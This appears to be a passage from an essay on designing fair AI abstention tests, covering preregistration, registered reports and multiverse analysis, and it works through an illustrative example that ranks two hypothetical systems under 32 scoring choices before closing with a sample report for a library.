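The newest study, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), gives a likely reason. It examined 2,006 sports science papers, of which 201 were preregistered. Among papers with a hypothesis, results fully supported it in 45% of the preregistered ones and in 56% or 57% of the rest. Bennett and colleagues call this difference negligible, which seems to understate it slightly, since clearly unsupported hypotheses were nearly twice as common in the preregistered papers (28% against 15%). But 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had posted a plan with a different hypothesis or none at all, and such a plan can't constrain the researchers.

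Registered reports are a stricter form, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the result. Van den Akker and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of that gap must come from the promise to publish, and researchers may also send their riskier ideas to such journals. Another benefit, according to *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, is that supporters and opponents of a theory can agree on a fair test before anyone knows the result. The paper adds that researchers very often depart even from detailed plans.

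None of these studies looked at AI tests, where a complete plan should be easier to write. A psychologist can't foresee every oddity in the data, but whoever writes an abstention test can post the questions, prompts and scoring program in advance, leaving very little to decide afterwards. Inviting the developers of rival systems to comment on the plan would also help when an author knows what suits their own system.

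A plan that only its author has seen proves little, since the author could write several and show only the one that fits the results. Moon and Terven et al. both disclose that they didn't publicly preregister their plans. Publicly registering a dated plan is better, but an author could still run the systems first, or register several plans and mention only one. An outsider can prevent both by withholding the questions until the plan is public and then running the test.

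A declaration of interests shows readers which choices to check first, but it doesn't change any score. The comparison of authors' own papers with neutral ones in biology suggests that these checks are needed. Outside testing limits authors more than a declaration does, though a developer can still choose which version of a system to submit.

### Thirty-two rankings

Even a perfect preregistered plan covers only one version of the test. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that a preregistered choice can be as arbitrary as any other, and that readers still don't know what the alternatives would have shown. They propose a multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices.

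Steegen and colleagues reanalysed two studies behind a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in one direction for single women and in the other for women in relationships. The original authors had made five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile. Steegen and colleagues found 120 reasonable combinations of these choices for the first study, and only 7 gave a statistically significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did.

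Much depended on how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The original researchers counted them as single, but counting them as in a relationship, or leaving them out, was just as reasonable. Hedged answers in an abstention test are ambiguous in the same way. Steegen and colleagues proposed a clearer question, which would have cut the 120 combinations to 40. An abstention test could likewise require a fixed phrase for declining, although Moon's results suggest that naming the phrase may change how often models decline.

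*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) presents a similar method with a standard chart. The researcher plots the results of all reasonable analyses as a curve, from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each result. The paper applies the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, 37 supported the claim with a statistically significant result. Four published critiques had each argued for different analyses, but readers could see from the curve how fragile the claim was without settling that argument.

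*Specification Curve* also describes how to preregister the whole curve, which is a good answer to the problem of an arbitrary plan. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought multiverse analysis to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithm is better depend heavily on the learning rate.

An abstention score needs only a small multiverse analysis. Suppose an author compares two systems on 1,000 questions, where System G guesses readily and System H abstains more often. The author considers four penalties (0.5, 1, 2 and 4), two prompts (a plain question, and one that offers "I don't know"), two graders, and two treatments of partly right answers (zero points, or the same as a wrong answer). These choices produce 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 rankings.

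With the plain question and the first grader, G gets 520 right and 360 wrong, and H gets 450 right and 200 wrong. When the prompt offers "I don't know", G gets 490 right and 150 wrong, and H gets 400 right and 80 wrong. The second grader's counts are slightly different. Neither prompt states a penalty, so each set of replies has one crossing, and eight crossings are enough to work out all 32 rankings:

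| Prompt | Grader | Partly right answers | G leads when L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | First | Zero points | 0.44 |
| Plain | First | Wrong | 0.41 |
| Plain | Second | Zero points | 0.48 |
| Plain | Second | Wrong | 0.45 |
| Offers "I don't know" | First | Zero points | 1.29 |
| Offers "I don't know" | First | Wrong | 1.13 |
| Offers "I don't know" | Second | Zero points | 1.64 |
| Offers "I don't know" | Second | Wrong | 1.38 |

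H comes first in 24 of the 32 rankings, but that count means very little because it depends on which penalties the author picked. With penalties of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, G would have come first in 20. The table does show that G leads only when the penalty is low, and that offering "I don't know" nearly triples the penalty at which G loses the lead. The graders and the partly right answers hardly affect the rankings.

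*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes reading a multiverse for the spread of results from reading it for the choices behind them, and argues that current charts serve the second purpose badly. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) likewise calls communicating such results an open problem. When there are thousands of combinations, an author who publishes them all can bury the result. Abstention scores are easier to report in full, because the crossing covers the choice of penalty and the other choices usually have only a few options. The full set of results can go in an appendix, with one sentence in the main text on which choices change the order.

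The author still decides which options are reasonable. In a guide to multiverse analysis, Short and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. An author could pad the set with near-duplicates that all favour one system, which is why Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant analyses. They also test the whole curve by shuffling the hurricanes' names many times to see what luck alone produces. Similarly, the author could randomly choose, for each question, whether to swap G's and H's replies, then recalculate all 32 rankings, and repeat this many times. One system would often win most of the rankings by luck, because they all use the same questions and many of the same replies.

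Many readers will still want a single number, which is reasonable when a library has to choose one system. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, show one way to provide it. Their task is working out which publications belong to which author. They combine three measures with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, report each measure separately, and test how far the weights can move before the ranking changes. They chose the weights themselves and tested them on their own artificial example, so the check is weaker than an outsider's would be. But a single number does little harm if the author reports the counts next to it and says how easily the ranking changes.

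### A model report

Suppose H's developer wrote the test of G and H for a library that wants a system for its enquiry desk. A short report could read as follows.

H's developer wrote this test, and the library's staff ran it. The developer published both prompts, the scoring program and the plan before receiving the questions from the library. H also led in a pilot on 100 other questions.

A right answer saves a librarian 5 minutes, "I don't know" saves nothing, and a wrong answer wastes 10 to 20 minutes. The penalty L for a wrong answer is therefore between 2 and 4, and the headline score uses 3. Both systems received the prompt that offers "I don't know" as an answer. Partly right answers score zero, and a run that failed twice would have counted as wrong.

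| Out of 1,000 questions | System G | System H |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 490 | 400 |
| Partly right | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong | 150 | 80 |
| Abstained | 330 | 500 |
| Failed twice | 0 | 0 |

| Points per 100 questions | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System G | 19 | 4 | −11 |
| System H | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G, never abstaining | −38 | −84 | −130 |
| H, never abstaining | −50 | −100 | −150 |

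H leads by 12 points at L = 3, with a standard error of about 5.4, but G is the better choice when the penalty is below 1.29. H also leads at penalties of 2 and 4 with either prompt, either grader and either treatment of partly right answers. Under the second grader, the lead at L = 3 falls to 7.5 points, which could be chance. The library has a reasonable case for choosing H, but a lead of 7.5 points would reach two standard errors only with about 2,000 questions. The replies and both graders' verdicts are public.
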